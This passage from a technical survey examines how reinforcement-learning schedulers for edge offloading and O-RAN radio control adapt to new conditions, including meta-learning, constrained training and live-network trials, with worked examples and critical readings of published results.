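The latency reduction of up to 25% reported in the abstract matches the result for the second graph shape after 100 updates, where meta-learning took 602 ms and HEFT took 802 ms. The fine-tuned network took 636 ms, so most of that lead comes from learning in general rather than from meta-learning. Over all test sets, including two with larger apps, meta-learning was 2% to 10% faster than fine-tuning after 100 updates and 1% to 6% faster after 20. Its final latency was 5% to 8% above the optimum, which is still a good result for a learned scheduler.

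The test conditions were easy in two respects. First, the link speeds and task counts lay between those used in training. The network trained at speeds including 4, 7, 10 and 13 Mbit/s, and the tests used the midpoints. Second, each phone has its own virtual machine on the server, so one phone's offloading never delays another's, and the conflict between the phone and the sensor cannot arise. Liu, Xie and Li (2025), in *Dynamic Task Offloading Scheme for Edge Computing via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, report that a later method of this type had 21% less delay and used 19% less energy than alternative schemes, also in simulation.

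### Sharing the starting point between edge servers

The outer update needs only the changes in weights, so several edge servers can train a common starting point without sharing their users' records. This approach is called federated meta-learning. Huang, Luo and Wang (2026), in *Heterogeneous Tasks Offloading in Vehicular Edge Computing*, designed such a system for cars that send parts of an application to roadside servers. Each server trains on its own region's task graphs and uploads the difference between its adapted weights and the common ones. A central server averages the differences, adds a fraction of the average to the common weights and sends the result back. A server at a new site starts from these weights and takes a few PPO steps to adapt.

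In simulation, the system settled at a lower delay than an earlier meta-learning method, plain PPO and DQN on graphs with 10, 15, 25 or 30 subtasks and on graphs of four different shapes. The paper presents these results only as curves and does not compare the system with a rule-based scheduler or an optimum. One program generated all the graphs, and the "new" ones have settings slightly different from the default, such as a density of 0.7 or 0.9 instead of 0.8. The paper gives an argument for the privacy benefit but does not test whether someone could infer a region's traffic from the weight changes that its server uploads.

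### Training across randomised systems

Domain randomisation means training on many simulated systems with randomly drawn properties, in the hope that the real system resembles some of them. Demirel and colleagues' link-adaptation agent benefited from this kind of broad training.

Randomisation alone produces a compromise if the policy's inputs do not identify the system it is controlling. Suppose the edge server in the worked example runs at 10 GHz half of the time and 5 GHz the other half, and the policy observes only the queue. Offloading then takes 0.2 + 0.15 × *q* seconds on average with *q* tasks waiting, so the best policy offloads with up to five tasks ahead. The right limit is eight for the fast server and three for the slow one. A policy that also receives the server's speed as an input can apply the correct one in each case.

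*Generalizable Pareto-Optimal Offloading with Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Edge Computing* describes GMORL, a scheduler in which a central agent sends each task to the cloud or to an edge server. The agent's inputs include the processor speeds, the number of edge servers, and the operator's weights for delay and energy. Each training round uses 64 simulated systems, with weights spread evenly from "only energy" to "only delay" and a random number of edge servers, from one to eight, with random speeds. One network learns from all of these systems over 4,000 rounds, or 25.6 million decisions.

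A server can be running any number of tasks, but a neural network needs an input of fixed length, so GMORL describes each server's workload as a histogram with a fixed number of entries. The first entry counts the running tasks with less than 1 Mbit left to process, the second counts those with 1 to 2 Mbit left, and so on. The last entry counts all tasks with more left than the other entries cover. For example, a server whose tasks have 0.4, 2.3 and 2.8 Mbit left gets the entries 1, 0, 2, followed by zeros.

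The histogram also keeps information that a simple total would lose. For example, if a server shares 2 Mbit/s equally among its tasks and already has two tasks with 1 and 9 Mbit left, a new 2 Mbit task finishes after 2.5 s. If the two existing tasks have 5 Mbit left each, the new one takes 3 s, although the number of tasks and the total work are the same.

To handle a varying number of servers, GMORL uses a network sized for a fixed maximum. It fills the entries of missing servers with −1 and sets the probability of choosing them to zero. The network therefore works for any number of servers up to the maximum, but the designers would have to build and train a new one to handle more.

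#### What an improvement of 121% means

GMORL's main result is a gain of up to 121% in hypervolume, a measure for schedulers with two conflicting goals. Each setting of the weights on these goals gives a pair of values, total delay and total energy use. The pairs that no other pair beats on both counts form the Pareto front. Hypervolume is the area between this front and a reference point, which the designers set at the worst delay and worst energy use among all the fronts they compared.

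A larger hypervolume is better, but a percentage change in it is hard to interpret because it depends on the reference point. With a reference point of 10 units of delay and 10 of energy, a scheduler that achieves 6 and 6 covers an area of 4 × 4 = 16, and one that achieves 4 and 4 covers 6 × 6 = 36. The second scheduler's hypervolume is 125% larger, while its delay and energy are each a third lower. With a reference point of 20 and 20, the same schedulers would cover 196 and 256, a gain of only 31%.

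The 121% is the gain over random decisions, which had a hypervolume of 29.0 against GMORL's 64.1. GMORL's lead was 10.7% over a more serious competitor, LinUCB, a simpler learning method that estimates the immediate reward of each choice and reached 57.9. The comparison with 101 separate policies, each trained for one setting of the weights on a system with fixed processor speeds, is more impressive. Together they reached 64.3, 0.3% more than the single network. At least in this simulator, an operator who changes the balance between delay and energy therefore loses almost nothing by using one policy. Xiao, Wang and colleagues pursue the same aim with a network that uses attention to adjust its decisions to the operator's preference.

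The designers also tested GMORL outside its training range. Edge servers ran at 1.75 to 2.25 GHz in training and at 1.5 to 2.5 GHz in the test, and the cloud server's range widened from 3.5 to 4.5 GHz to 3.0 to 5.0 GHz. With six edge servers, GMORL's hypervolume was 1.7% below that of a policy trained on the wider range. With nine edge servers, one more than in training, there was a visible gap, but the paper doesn't give its size. When they varied the number of servers, the designers scaled the average task size so that demand matched total capacity. A new site with too few servers for its workload would be a harder test.

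### Networks that accept any number of servers or tasks

If the places of missing servers in a fixed-length list are simply filled in, the network has to learn separately what each place means. *Towards Generalizable RL-Based Task Offloading for Vehicular Edge Computing*, by Memedi, Masoudifar and colleagues, compares two DQN agents in a setting where parked or passing cars process one another's tasks, so the number of available computers keeps changing. One agent uses a list with 20 places and puts zeros in those of missing cars. The other uses a set-based network that applies the same function to every idle car, relates the results to one another through attention, and outputs one value per car, so it can handle any number of cars in any order.

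Both agents trained on a straight road with at most 16 cars and then ran without further training on three real road layouts (two intersections and a roundabout). The set-based agent always picked the fastest idle car, while the other agent's choices became much worse. Places 17 to 20 of the second agent's list had never contained a car in training, so there was no data to train the weights attached to them.

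The comparison isolates the effect of the network's design well, but the scheduling problem is trivial. The reward is 2 for giving a task to the fastest idle car in time, 0 if that car finishes late, and −10 for choosing any other car, even one that would meet the deadline. A one-line rule that picks the fastest idle car would get the top score. The simulation also leaves out radio conditions, which change a lot at a busy junction.

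Graph networks apply the same idea to tasks that depend on one another. A graph attention network updates each task's description with a weighted average of its neighbours' descriptions, and learns how to set the weights. Repeating the update spreads information along the dependencies, so a task's description reflects what has to happen before and after it. Because the update function is the same for every task, the network can process graphs of any size or shape. Wang, Hu and colleagues' encoding, by contrast, represents dependencies as position numbers and limits each task to 12 direct predecessors.

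Cao and Deng (2023), in *Dependent Task Offloading in Edge Computing Using GNN and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, schedule several users' apps at once by joining their task graphs at a common starting node. They first train the graph network in the cloud, without rewards, then use PPO to train the scheduler on its output. They argue that training the two together, as an earlier method did, makes real-time scheduling difficult. Their scheduler outperformed the other methods on synthetic graphs, but the system had fixed link speeds and equally fast edge servers. *Transformer-based representation for chained DAG task offloading under service constraints* (2026) extends the approach to apps that run repeatedly as users move, where each run depends on the previous one and each edge server offers only some of the services that tasks need.

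### Causal methods: learning what actually causes a delay

A policy that can process a new graph may still make poor decisions about it, because it may have learned a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in training but is not the reason for good results. Suppose that video tasks at the training site arrive only in the evening, when the edge server is busy. An agent could learn to keep video tasks on the phone, and it would earn the same reward as if it had learned to keep tasks on the phone when the queue is long. At a site where people send video in the morning, when the server is idle, it would still run every video task on the slow phone.

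*Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, notes that acting in the environment does not protect an agent from this. For example, an agent that recommends web pages may learn to favour clickbait wording if the pages people click on in training always have it. A causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, helps trace the source of the correlation. In the video example, the queue length influences the delay, and the time of day influences both the queue and the type of task. The type of task has no effect of its own, so a policy based on the causal graph would ignore it.

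Some researchers combine this idea with a form of meta-learning in which the policy summarises a short record of experience to infer which environment it is in. *CausalCOMRL* (2025) gives the example of a simulated walking robot whose reward was high when its upper body leaned at a certain angle. The angle depended on conditions such as the starting speed, so a summary that includes it can mislead the policy in a new environment where those conditions differ. When several properties of the environment change at once, a summary that mixes them up also transfers badly, so *CATAL*, by Cong, Yu and Lan, trains each part of the summary to track one property. For a scheduler, these properties might be server speed, link quality and arrival rate.

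The case for causal methods in scheduling still rests mostly on analogy with robots. A designer with a simulator can break spurious correlations more easily by sampling the time of day, the type of task and the queue length independently during training. Causal methods would be more useful for learning from records of a live network, where the designer cannot control the arrivals.

### Continual learning and the cost of training

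Boscaro, Mason and colleagues (2024), in *To Train or Not to Train*, measured what users lose when a scheduler keeps learning on the same processors that serve them. Simulations usually ignore this loss.

The simulation has one edge server with 20 units of capacity. Users send short jobs of 1 to 3 time slots and long jobs of 8 to 12, each of which needs 5 to 10 units. A double DQN agent starts at most one waiting job per slot. The reward for starting a job is its length, reduced if the job has waited for more than half of its deadline. The agent receives a penalty for every job whose deadline passes. The agent's network improves only when the server runs a training job, which occupies all 20 units for one slot.

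The simplest strategy is to train at regular intervals. Training every 10 slots takes up 10% of the server, on top of the 30% that users request on average. The agent learned a clearly worse policy when it trained every 10 or 20 slots than at longer intervals. Training every 400 slots takes up only 0.25% of the server, but the agent learned too slowly.

Boscaro and colleagues' other strategy looks for moments when training does little harm. At the start of each slot it computes

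ψ(s) = max Q(s*, a) + 0.4 × (max Q(s*, a) − max Q(s, a))

where *s* is the current state, *s\** is the same state with a training job added, and both maxima run over the agent's actions. Suppose the server is quiet, with a best Q-value of 10 that a training job would reduce to 9.5. Then ψ is 9.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 9.3. If the server is busy and the value would fall from 4 to 1, ψ is 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2. The server trains only when ψ is higher than in 99% of recent slots, so roughly one slot in a hundred. The strategy relies on the agent's own Q-values, which are poor at first, so it keeps to regular intervals until the prediction errors are small enough.

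With a constant load of 30%, every learning agent initially earned less reward than shortest-job-first, a fixed rule that needs no training. The agent trained at regular intervals took more than 400 episodes of 1,000 slots to make up the lost reward, and the agent using the adaptive strategy took about 50 fewer. If a slot lasted 10 ms, 400 episodes would be over an hour of service.

A fixed policy, trained at 10% load and never updated, served as the baseline while the load rose steadily from 10% to 30% over 1,500 episodes. It was ahead at first because it lost no capacity to training, but both learning agents overtook it after about 400 episodes, when the load had reached roughly 15%. In a final test at 30%, both agents clearly outperformed the fixed policy, and the adaptive strategy did best.

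The experiment provides good evidence that a policy trained at one load becomes outdated, but weaker evidence for continual learning as the remedy, because it doesn't include a fixed policy trained in advance on loads from 10% to 30%. Such a policy would need no further training in use and might do equally well here. Continual learning should have a clearer advantage when nobody can predict how far the load will rise.

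### New conditions from the same simulator

In nearly all of these studies, the new test conditions come from the same simulator as the training conditions, with different settings. The equations for delay, queueing and transmission stay the same. Memedi and colleagues go furthest by using real road layouts, but their model of how cars process tasks is unchanged, and they omit the radio link in both training and testing. These tests measure whether a policy can cope with new values of quantities the designer chose to vary. A real site may also differ in ways that the simulator leaves out.

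The GMORL paper, for example, gives a formula for the interference between users who upload at the same time, but simplifies its model by assuming there is none. By that formula, a signal 100 times as strong as the background noise carries about 6.7 bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth, but only about 1 if another equally strong user shares the frequency. The upload in the worked example would then take about 0.33 s instead of 0.05 s. Running the trained policy with the interference term included would have tested a change of mechanism with little extra effort.

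Inputs can also be wrong in ways that a simulator does not reproduce. GMORL takes each server's nominal processor speed as an input. If another service takes half of the processor, that input stays at 10 GHz, and the policy would choose as if the whole processor were free. The phone in the worked example could handle this with a simple rule. If the server needed *s* seconds for the phone's most recent offloaded task, the phone offloads as long as 0.05 + *s* × (*q* + 1) is below 1 s. When the server slows down, *s* rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and the limit falls from eight waiting tasks to three after one measurement. Learned methods for fast adaptation should have to outperform a rule like this.

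### Who bears the cost of the trial decisions

Even when a scheduler adapts in a few gradient steps, each step needs experience from the new environment. On the first graph shape, Wang, Hu and colleagues' method needed nine updates to outperform the HEFT rule. At 20 trial schedules per graph in each update, that is 180 runs of the app in which the user would on average have been better off with HEFT. The full 100 updates take 2,000 runs, or 25 minutes of continuous use for a single graph at about 0.75 s per run.

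A phone could instead calculate the delay of each trial schedule from the link speed and task sizes, without making anyone wait. The policy would then adapt to the phone's model of the network, including any errors in it. The phone could also use this model to search for a good schedule directly, for example by testing 2,000 small changes to the HEFT schedule. Wang, Hu and colleagues did not include such a search, so it is unclear whether the learned starting point is worth training when a usable model exists.

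Trial decisions matter more when a late answer is dangerous. Huang, Luo and Wang give autonomous driving as an application, and PPO keeps choosing some actions at random while it adapts. Boscaro and colleagues' agents take a random action in 10% of slots while they learn, or about 100 random actions per episode. Some of these actions start a less urgent job while another misses its deadline. The reported training overhead includes only processor time, not the loss of users' trust when answers are late.

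A policy that needs no adaptation avoids these trials, but it can respond only to changes that show up in its inputs. A policy that adapts can respond to other changes if they are detected, which is difficult to do reliably in an operating network. Adaptation also changes the policy's weights, so an operator would have to retest the policy after each round.

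## Moving from a simulator to a live network

In *Beyond Link Quality*, Shin, Kang and colleagues (2026) at the South Korean research institute ETRI measured what happens to offloaded tasks on a real private 5G network. They found delays that a typical offloading simulator does not model.

### Sleeping modems and busy servers

The test device is a robot's on-board computer. It uses a vision-language model (a neural network that takes images and text) to answer questions about camera images, such as whether it is safe to go straight ahead. A small model runs on the robot and a larger, more accurate one on the edge server. The time limit is 1, 2 or 4 s, depending on the length of the answer.

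A 5G modem that has sent nothing for a while enters a power-saving state and has to reconnect before it can send. The modem had to reconnect in 1 of 180 trials after idle gaps of up to 10 s, and in 62 of 105 trials after gaps of 11 to 20 s. Reconnecting added about 0.3 s, which would triple the delay in the worked example, where offloading to an idle server takes 0.15 s. The modem does not report its state, so a scheduler has to estimate it from the time since the last offload.

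When ten other clients used the server, the larger model's median response time rose from 0.83 s to 10.1 s. A weak signal had less effect. Even with frequent interruptions at the edge of coverage, at most 15% of the questions were answered late, and offloading still used far less energy than running the small model on the robot.

The modem's power-saving state also links one decision to the next, much as the queue links the phone's decision to the sensor's delay. Suppose the robot has to locate people and their limbs in each camera frame within 0.3 s. Offloading a frame uses 26% less energy than processing it on the robot, but if the modem is asleep, the first offloaded frame takes about 0.39 s and misses the limit. Shin and colleagues measure energy in units of one local run and add a penalty of 10 for a violation. The first frame incurs that penalty and also uses about 4.1 units of extra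 energy. Each later offloaded frame saves 0.26 units, which makes up for the first after about 54 frames, or less than 4 s of video.

A scheduler that considers only the present frame never accepts a loss of 14.1 to gain 0.26, so it keeps every frame on the robot and the modem stays asleep. A scheduler that plans ahead also needs a high enough discount factor. A permanent saving of 0.26 per frame is worth 0.26 / (1 − γ), which is 2.6 at γ = 0.9, less than the loss, and 52 at the 0.995 that Shin and colleagues chose. In their simulation, the short-sighted LinUCB method stopped offloading for good after a single penalised attempt. Much more exploration prevented this, but the method then received less reward in other tests.

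### A policy trained on replayed drives

The ETRI scheduler is a PPO policy with 12 inputs. They cover the radio signal (four measures), the computation the task needs, the robot's power mode, the modem's estimated state, the time since the last offload, the previous decision, and the number of requests from other clients at the server. The policy chooses between the robot and the server, and the reward for each request is

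reward = −e − 10 × v + 0.567 × g

where *e* is the energy relative to a local run, *v* is 1 if the answer is late and 0 otherwise, and *g* is the average score of the chosen model on that type of question, between 0 and 1. Raising the penalty from 10 to 100 increased energy use by 18% and did not reduce violations.

Shin and colleagues built their simulator from delays and energy use measured on about 100,000 real requests, and from signal strength recorded on three drives. For training, they cut the recordings into pieces of 30 to 90 s, then shuffled, reversed and shifted them to produce 8.2 million requests. The tests replay the same drives in their original order, so they provide little evidence about performance at other sites. When the team held one drive out of training, the violation rate changed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

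In the main test, the number of other clients using the server varied between 0, 2, 5 and 10. The policy violated the limit on 23.6% of questions, compared with 40.4% for SW-UCB, an earlier learning method. SW-UCB keeps a running average of the cost of offloading at each level of signal strength. Each load phase brought only about 32 questions, spread over about 18 signal levels, which was too few for its averages to keep up with the load. The 23.6% is the average of four training runs and excludes a fifth, which failed with 33.6%. Including it would raise the average to 25.6%.

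The team then ran the policies on the real device, with a load generator on the server. The table gives the share of questions answered late in each power mode, and the average energy use relative to never offloading.

| Scheduler | Fastest mode | 30 W mode | 15 W mode | Average | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never offload | 0.0% | 100% | 100% | 66.7% | 1.00 |
| SW-UCB | 47.1% | 56.2% | 66.4% | 56.6% | 0.88 |
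| Load-threshold rule | 1.6% | 50.1% | 46.4% | 32.7% | 0.57 |
| PPO | 1.4% | 51.0% | 47.1% | 33.2% | 0.60 |

The drop in violations from 47.1% to 1.4% in the fastest mode mostly reflects how badly SW-UCB did. In that mode the small model always answers in time, so a robot that never offloads has no violations. Compared with that robot, PPO uses 23% less energy and gives somewhat better answers. In the two slower modes the small model misses every limit, and most short and medium questions that arrive while the server is busy will be late wherever they run.

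The load-threshold rule keeps a question on the robot when the number of other requests at the server reaches a set value. Shin and colleagues tuned this value for each task and power mode on the training drives, and the rule matched PPO both in simulation (23.4% violations) and on the device. They conclude that the gain over SW-UCB comes from what the scheduler observes, not from learning. Most of the drop in violations was possible without observing the load. A PPO policy that observed only the signal still reached 24.5% in simulation by learning to stay local in the fastest mode and offload in the others, but it used 25% more energy.

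Learning adds convenience and some tolerance of new conditions. One policy covers every task and power mode, while the rule needs a threshold for each combination. At load levels that never occurred in training, the policy's violation rate was 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points lower than the rule's. But the policy did worse than the rule when the server could process two or four questions at once instead of one. It had learned how long a queue of five takes on a server with one slot, so it overestimated the wait. It would need retraining whenever the operator upgrades the server.

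The simulator also underestimated violations. For the fastest mode under matching conditions, it predicted violation rates of 0.2% for PPO and 36.0% for SW-UCB, but the rates measured on the device were 1.4% and 47.1%. The uplink delay was 250 to 400 ms during the device runs, compared with about 100 ms in earlier runs with the same equipment.

### Late, noisy and missing reports

In all of these runs, including those on the device, the policy read the exact server load from the test schedule. A real server would have to report it. In a separate simulation, a report that arrived 10 s late raised violations only from 23.5% to 24.4%. Violations reached 27.8% when the policy relied on the load figure returned with each offloaded answer, because after switching to local processing it received no more answers and did not find out when the load had gone. A small periodic report from the server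 would avoid this. When the reported load was off by up to two requests, the policy's violations rose to 29.2%, compared with 26.2% for the rule.

In cellular networks, too, live measurements may arrive irregularly or not at all, as Polese, Bonati and colleagues (2021) note in *ColO-RAN*. They therefore passed the measurements to their agents through an autoencoder, a network that compresses ten successive reports of three measurements into three numbers. They trained it with random entries set to zero. Agents with the autoencoder generally did better than one that received the raw data, but the comparison does not show whether the compression or the training with missing entries helped.

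A scheduler cannot observe some of the quantities it is meant to control. In *A Comparative Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based xApps in O-RAN*, Tsampazi, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) wanted agents that keep delay low, but a base station cannot measure the delay that an application experiences, so they used the number of bytes waiting to be sent as a substitute. An agent can keep that number near zero while delay elsewhere on the path pushes the total above what the operator promised.

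### Where O-RAN places a learned controller

The robot's owner can install a policy on the robot. A policy that steers base stations has to fit into the operator's control system, and O-RAN provides a place for it, the RAN intelligent controller (RIC), where RAN stands for radio access network. There are two such controllers, and they work at different speeds:

- The near-real-time controller makes decisions every 10 ms to 1 s and can serve hundreds of base-station units. Its programs are the xApps.
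- The non-real-time controller works at intervals longer than 1 s. It collects data in bulk, trains models and keeps a catalogue of them. Its programs are called rApps.

An xApp can set how many resource blocks each slice gets, as CMARS does, and choose the conventional rule that distributes them within the slice. It is too slow to distribute the blocks itself, because time slots last a millisecond or less. Researchers have also proposed dApps, which would run inside the base station and decide in under 10 ms, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* describes them as less mature in the specifications.

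The link between xApp and base station limits the policy further. When a base station connects, it lists the functions it supports, and an xApp can read and control only those. If a policy was trained in a simulator on exact queue lengths, the real base station may not report them.

### Why training starts offline

O-RAN requires developers to train and validate every model offline before deployment. *Intelligence and Learning in O-RAN for Data-driven NextG Cellular Networks* (2020) explains that learning usually starts from random weights. On a live network, real users would bear the consequences of the first decisions. The paper still allows online learning after the offline stage. *Safe and Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning-based O-RAN Slicing* (2023) interprets the specifications as ruling out online training but permitting online fine-tuning. Its agents therefore start with a low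 rate of random actions, which then decreases. Likewise, in the O-RAN use cases that ETSI (2025) published, offline training is the first mandatory step for an rApp that optimises network slice resources.

Offline training needs records that show what happened after each decision. To simulate an agent's action, Polese and colleagues look up a recorded moment when the network was in the same state and took the same action, and use the state that followed. This works only for combinations of state and action that appear in the records, a weakness that conservative learning methods try to limit. Operators tend to store measurements, commands and outcomes in separate systems with different timing, so someone has to align them before training. Public data sets from production networks that include the decisions are scarce, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*.

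Researchers therefore use testbeds to fill much of the gap between simulators and live networks. Colosseum, a wireless emulator in the United States, connects real radios through hardware that imitates the channels between them. Polese and colleagues used it to run seven base stations and 42 users with channels modelled on central Rome, and recorded over 73 hours of data. *OpenRAN Gym* (Bonati, Polese and colleagues, 2022) provides tools to move an xApp from Colosseum to over-the-air testbeds, including ones in Salt Lake City and New York.

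Testbeds also expose side effects of the reward. Tsampazi and colleagues trained 12 xApps offline and compared them on Colosseum with one base station and three slices. The best xApp for video gave it a median of 4.17 Mbit/s and let the sensor slice send 16 packets. The best xApp for sensors let them send 37 packets but reduced video to 3.64 Mbit/s. Both used the same reward weights but differed in the discount factor and in whether the agent also chose the scheduling rule within each slice. An operator might not expect these two settings to affect which customers get worse service.

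### What users lose during live fine-tuning

Polese and colleagues also measured the effect of training on a running network. They first trained a PPO agent on recorded data in which each video user received 4 Mbit/s and the other users less than 0.1 Mbit/s. The agent divided 50 resource blocks among three slices and chose a scheduling rule for each slice. They then installed the agent on an emulated base station, gave every user the same 1.5 Mbit/s of traffic and let the agent continue training.

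The agent adapted, and the cell's 80th-percentile throughput was 2 Mbit/s higher than with the version trained only offline. On the old traffic, the two versions performed about equally. The agent needed 12,360 further training steps, about 30% fewer than in the offline stage, but these took longer in real time because it could explore 45 network configurations at once offline and only one on a live network.

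The video users' throughput was lower and more variable while the agent tried random actions than at the start. It recovered as the agent settled and was highest after exploration had stopped. The results include throughput but not breaches of service agreements, so they do not show how many breaches an operator would have had. Polese and colleagues still concluded that an operator may be unable to tolerate online training on a production network.

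Moving the agent to an indoor testbed with one base station and three smartphones disrupted its training less than changing the traffic had. If that holds elsewhere, operators have more reason to worry about new kinds of traffic than about new buildings.

To protect users, a new policy can first run in shadow mode, receiving live measurements and computing decisions while the old controller stays in charge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* notes that this can reveal decisions that come too late or break a limit. It cannot show what would have happened if the network had followed those decisions. In the worked example, a shadow policy's decision to send the phone's task to the server would not lengthen the real queue, so the measurements would not show the extra delay to the sensor.

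### Noticing that a policy has gone stale

Conditions can also change while a policy is in use, which engineers call drift. *RLOps* (2021) was an early call for procedures to maintain and update models whose training data do not match the deployment site.

Drift is hard to detect from performance alone. Suppose the phone's policy offloads when fewer than nine tasks are waiting. If the site becomes so busy that nine are always waiting, the phone runs every task itself and the delay rises to 1 s, but the policy is still optimal. If instead the server slows to half its speed with six tasks waiting, the phone offloads expecting a delay of 0.75 s but gets the result after 1.45 s. The policy is now wrong, because the phone could have run the task itself in 1 s. An alarm on average delay would go off in both cases, while an alarm that compares expected with measured delay would go off only in the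 second, where retraining helps.

By August 2026, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* had found no O-RAN study of learned control that carried out every step from detecting drift to validating the retrained policy, and none that compared retraining on a schedule with retraining in response to an alarm. Work on continual learning in O-RAN has mostly dealt with traffic classification and intrusion detection. The O-RAN specifications cover the general life cycle of a model, but there are no common conventions for when a new policy may replace an old one or how to roll back the change.

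*ADORN* (Subudhi, Chirumamilla and colleagues, 2026) addresses when to retrain. It forecasts traffic with eight LSTMs, one for each typical traffic pattern, and a Q-learning agent decides after each stretch of traffic whether to retrain the LSTM in use. The agent observes only the mean and variance of the traffic. It is rewarded for retraining when the forecast error is above 25% and for leaving the model alone when the error is below that, and is penalised otherwise.

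After 300 training episodes on data from Colosseum, the agent retrained one to three times per episode, and its forecast error was 17% to 18%. The error was 15% to 16% with retraining at all eight opportunities, and 18% to 19% with retraining at random, about four times. Compared with retraining at every opportunity, the agent saved a good deal of computing and lost a little accuracy.

*ADORN* does not compare its agent with the obvious alternative, a rule that retrains whenever the measured error exceeds 25%. This rule would earn the highest immediate reward at every step, because the reward uses the same threshold and the system already computes the error before the agent acts. The study also has no run without retraining. Even random retraining kept the error well under 25%, so it is unclear how much drift there was to handle. The models in *ADORN* only forecast traffic. Retraining a scheduler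 is harder, because its decisions change the data it learns from.

### Learned radio control in service

Commercial networks already use neural networks for link adaptation, the radio task that Demirel and colleagues' agents learned in simulation. Ericsson sells software for this task. IEEE ComSoc's *AT&T and Ericsson boost Cloud RAN performance with AI-native software* describes it as a learning algorithm that predicts link quality and sets the data rate for each transmission interval. Bell Canada ran the first field test in 2025. Fierce Network's *Bell Canada tests Ericsson's AI-native link adaptation tech* reports gains of up to 20% in download speed and 10% in spectral efficiency, the number of bits sent per unit of radio spectrum.

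T-Mobile in the United States has since begun large-scale trials of the software on live traffic. TelecomTV's *T-Mobile 5G-Advanced network achieves world first with Ericsson AI-RAN innovation* reports that spectral efficiency rose by close to 10% and download speed by up to 15% compared with the older rule-based methods. Ericsson says these results match earlier tests in smaller areas, which is the best sign so far that the gains carry over to new places. TelecomLead's *Ericsson Launches AI in RAN Software to Boost 5G Performance* reports that the first features went on sale in the second quarter of 2026. By September, about 15 Ericsson customers were running live deployments or trials, according to Tomás (2026) in *Ericsson says telco-grade AI RAN must deliver measurable gains at scale*.

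These figures come from the companies that sell or use the software, and "up to" refers to the best case. They are close to the gains of 10% to 20% that Demirel and colleagues measured for their DQN agent. But the commercial product may work differently, since a neural network that predicts link quality can learn from recorded data without reinforcement learning.

Link adaptation is also a low-risk place to start, because a wrong choice does little harm and the next one follows almost at once. By contrast, a scheduler that gives a slice too few resource blocks for a whole second can break a service agreement. For that kind of decision, an operator would need violation rates from live cells, including the worst ones, which average speed gains do not show.

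*AI-RAN gets real* (Blackman, 2026) reports that, on its live network, the Australian operator Optus has improved link adaptation and become better at predicting and compensating for gaps in coverage. It also cites the South Korean operator SK Telecom on the difficulty of scaling such functions across networks with equipment from several vendors.

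## Training under constraints and from logged data

If an operator promises that at most 10% of a sensor's answers will be late, the designer needs to choose a penalty that produces this rate, and Golla and colleagues' results show how easy it is to choose the wrong one. Constrained training takes the limit as an input and adjusts the penalty during training. The agent still learns by trial and error, so some methods correct forbidden actions before they take effect. Offline reinforcement learning avoids trials by learning from records of past decisions.

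### A penalty that follows the violation rate

A constrained Markov decision process has the usual states, actions and reward, plus a cost with a limit. Let R(π) be the expected reward of a policy π, C(π) its average cost, such as the share of late answers, and *d* the limit. The task is to

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

The usual approach, called Lagrangian, folds the limit into a single score:

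L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ × (C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ acts as the price of a violation. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (C(π) − d))

where η is a step size. The price rises while the violation rate exceeds its limit and falls, at most to zero, while the rate is below it. CMARS adjusts its price on SLA violations in this way.

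In the phone and sensor example with eight tasks waiting, suppose the sensor's task follows the phone's in 40% of cases and is late after 1 s. Offloading the phone's task saves an average of 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.01 s of total delay but makes the sensor late in 40% of cases. If the phone keeps its task, the sensor is never late. The limit is 10%, and η is 0.04.

| Update | Price λ | Net gain from offloading (0.01 − 0.4 × λ) | Phone's choice | Late answers | New λ |
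|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0100 | offload | 40% | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.0052 | offload | 40% | 0.024 |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.0004 | offload | 40% | 0.036 |
| 4 | 0.036 | −0.0044 | keep | 0% | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.032 | −0.0028 | keep | 0% | 0.028 |
| 6 | 0.028 | −0.0012 | keep | 0% | 0.024 |

After the sixth update, the price is back at 0.024 and the cycle repeats from the third update. The phone then offloads in one round out of four, and the average share of late answers is exactly 10%, although no single round has that share.

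The best policy within the limit is random and offloads 25% of the time. Engineers usually remove randomness after training by always taking the most probable action, which here means the phone always keeps its task. That is safe but gives up the small gain. With a limit of 24%, the best policy would offload 60% of the time. Removing its randomness would make the phone always offload, and the sensor would be late in 40% of cases. The violation rate therefore has to be measured again after the randomness is removed.

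### When no policy can meet the limit

Suppose a poor radio link makes the sensor late in 15% of cases even when the phone keeps its task, and offloading raises this to 40%. The penalty weight rises by 0.012 per update until the phone stops offloading, after the fourth update. The violation rate is then 15%, still over the limit, so the weight keeps rising by 0.002 per update. After another thousand updates it has passed 2, and the scheduler would add 0.02 s to every task to lower the violation rate by one percentage point.

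Even after the link recovers and the sensor is never late, the penalty weight falls by only 0.004 per update, so it takes about 500 updates to return to a sensible level. Until then, the scheduler almost ignores delay. An operator should therefore check before training whether any policy can meet the limit, or at least cap the weight and treat reaching the cap as a warning.

*Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses this unbounded growth of the penalty weight in a proof. If violations stayed above the limit by a fixed amount forever, the weight would grow until every violating policy scored worse than one that meets the limit, and the agent would have to switch. The proof assumes that some policy meets the limit with room to spare (Slater's condition) and that the agent finds the best policy at each weight. Neural networks often miss the best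 policy, as the gaps to the optimum in Golla and colleagues' systems show.

Even when both conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that training keeps returning to policies that meet the limit. Stopping training after the third update in the table would leave a policy with 40% late answers. Golla and colleagues' constrained PPO similarly stopped training before its penalty weight had risen far enough.

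That paper tests its algorithm, Safe-Deep Q-Learning, on an emergency base station that reaches four rescue teams through a reflecting panel. Each team needs a minimum signal quality. The algorithm found a setting that met this requirement in all 100 test episodes, compared with 81% for an ordinary DQN. It used 9.96 W and the DQN used 6.75 W, but a good part of the DQN's lower power use came from not serving every team. With no failures in 100 independent episodes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true failure rate is about 3%.

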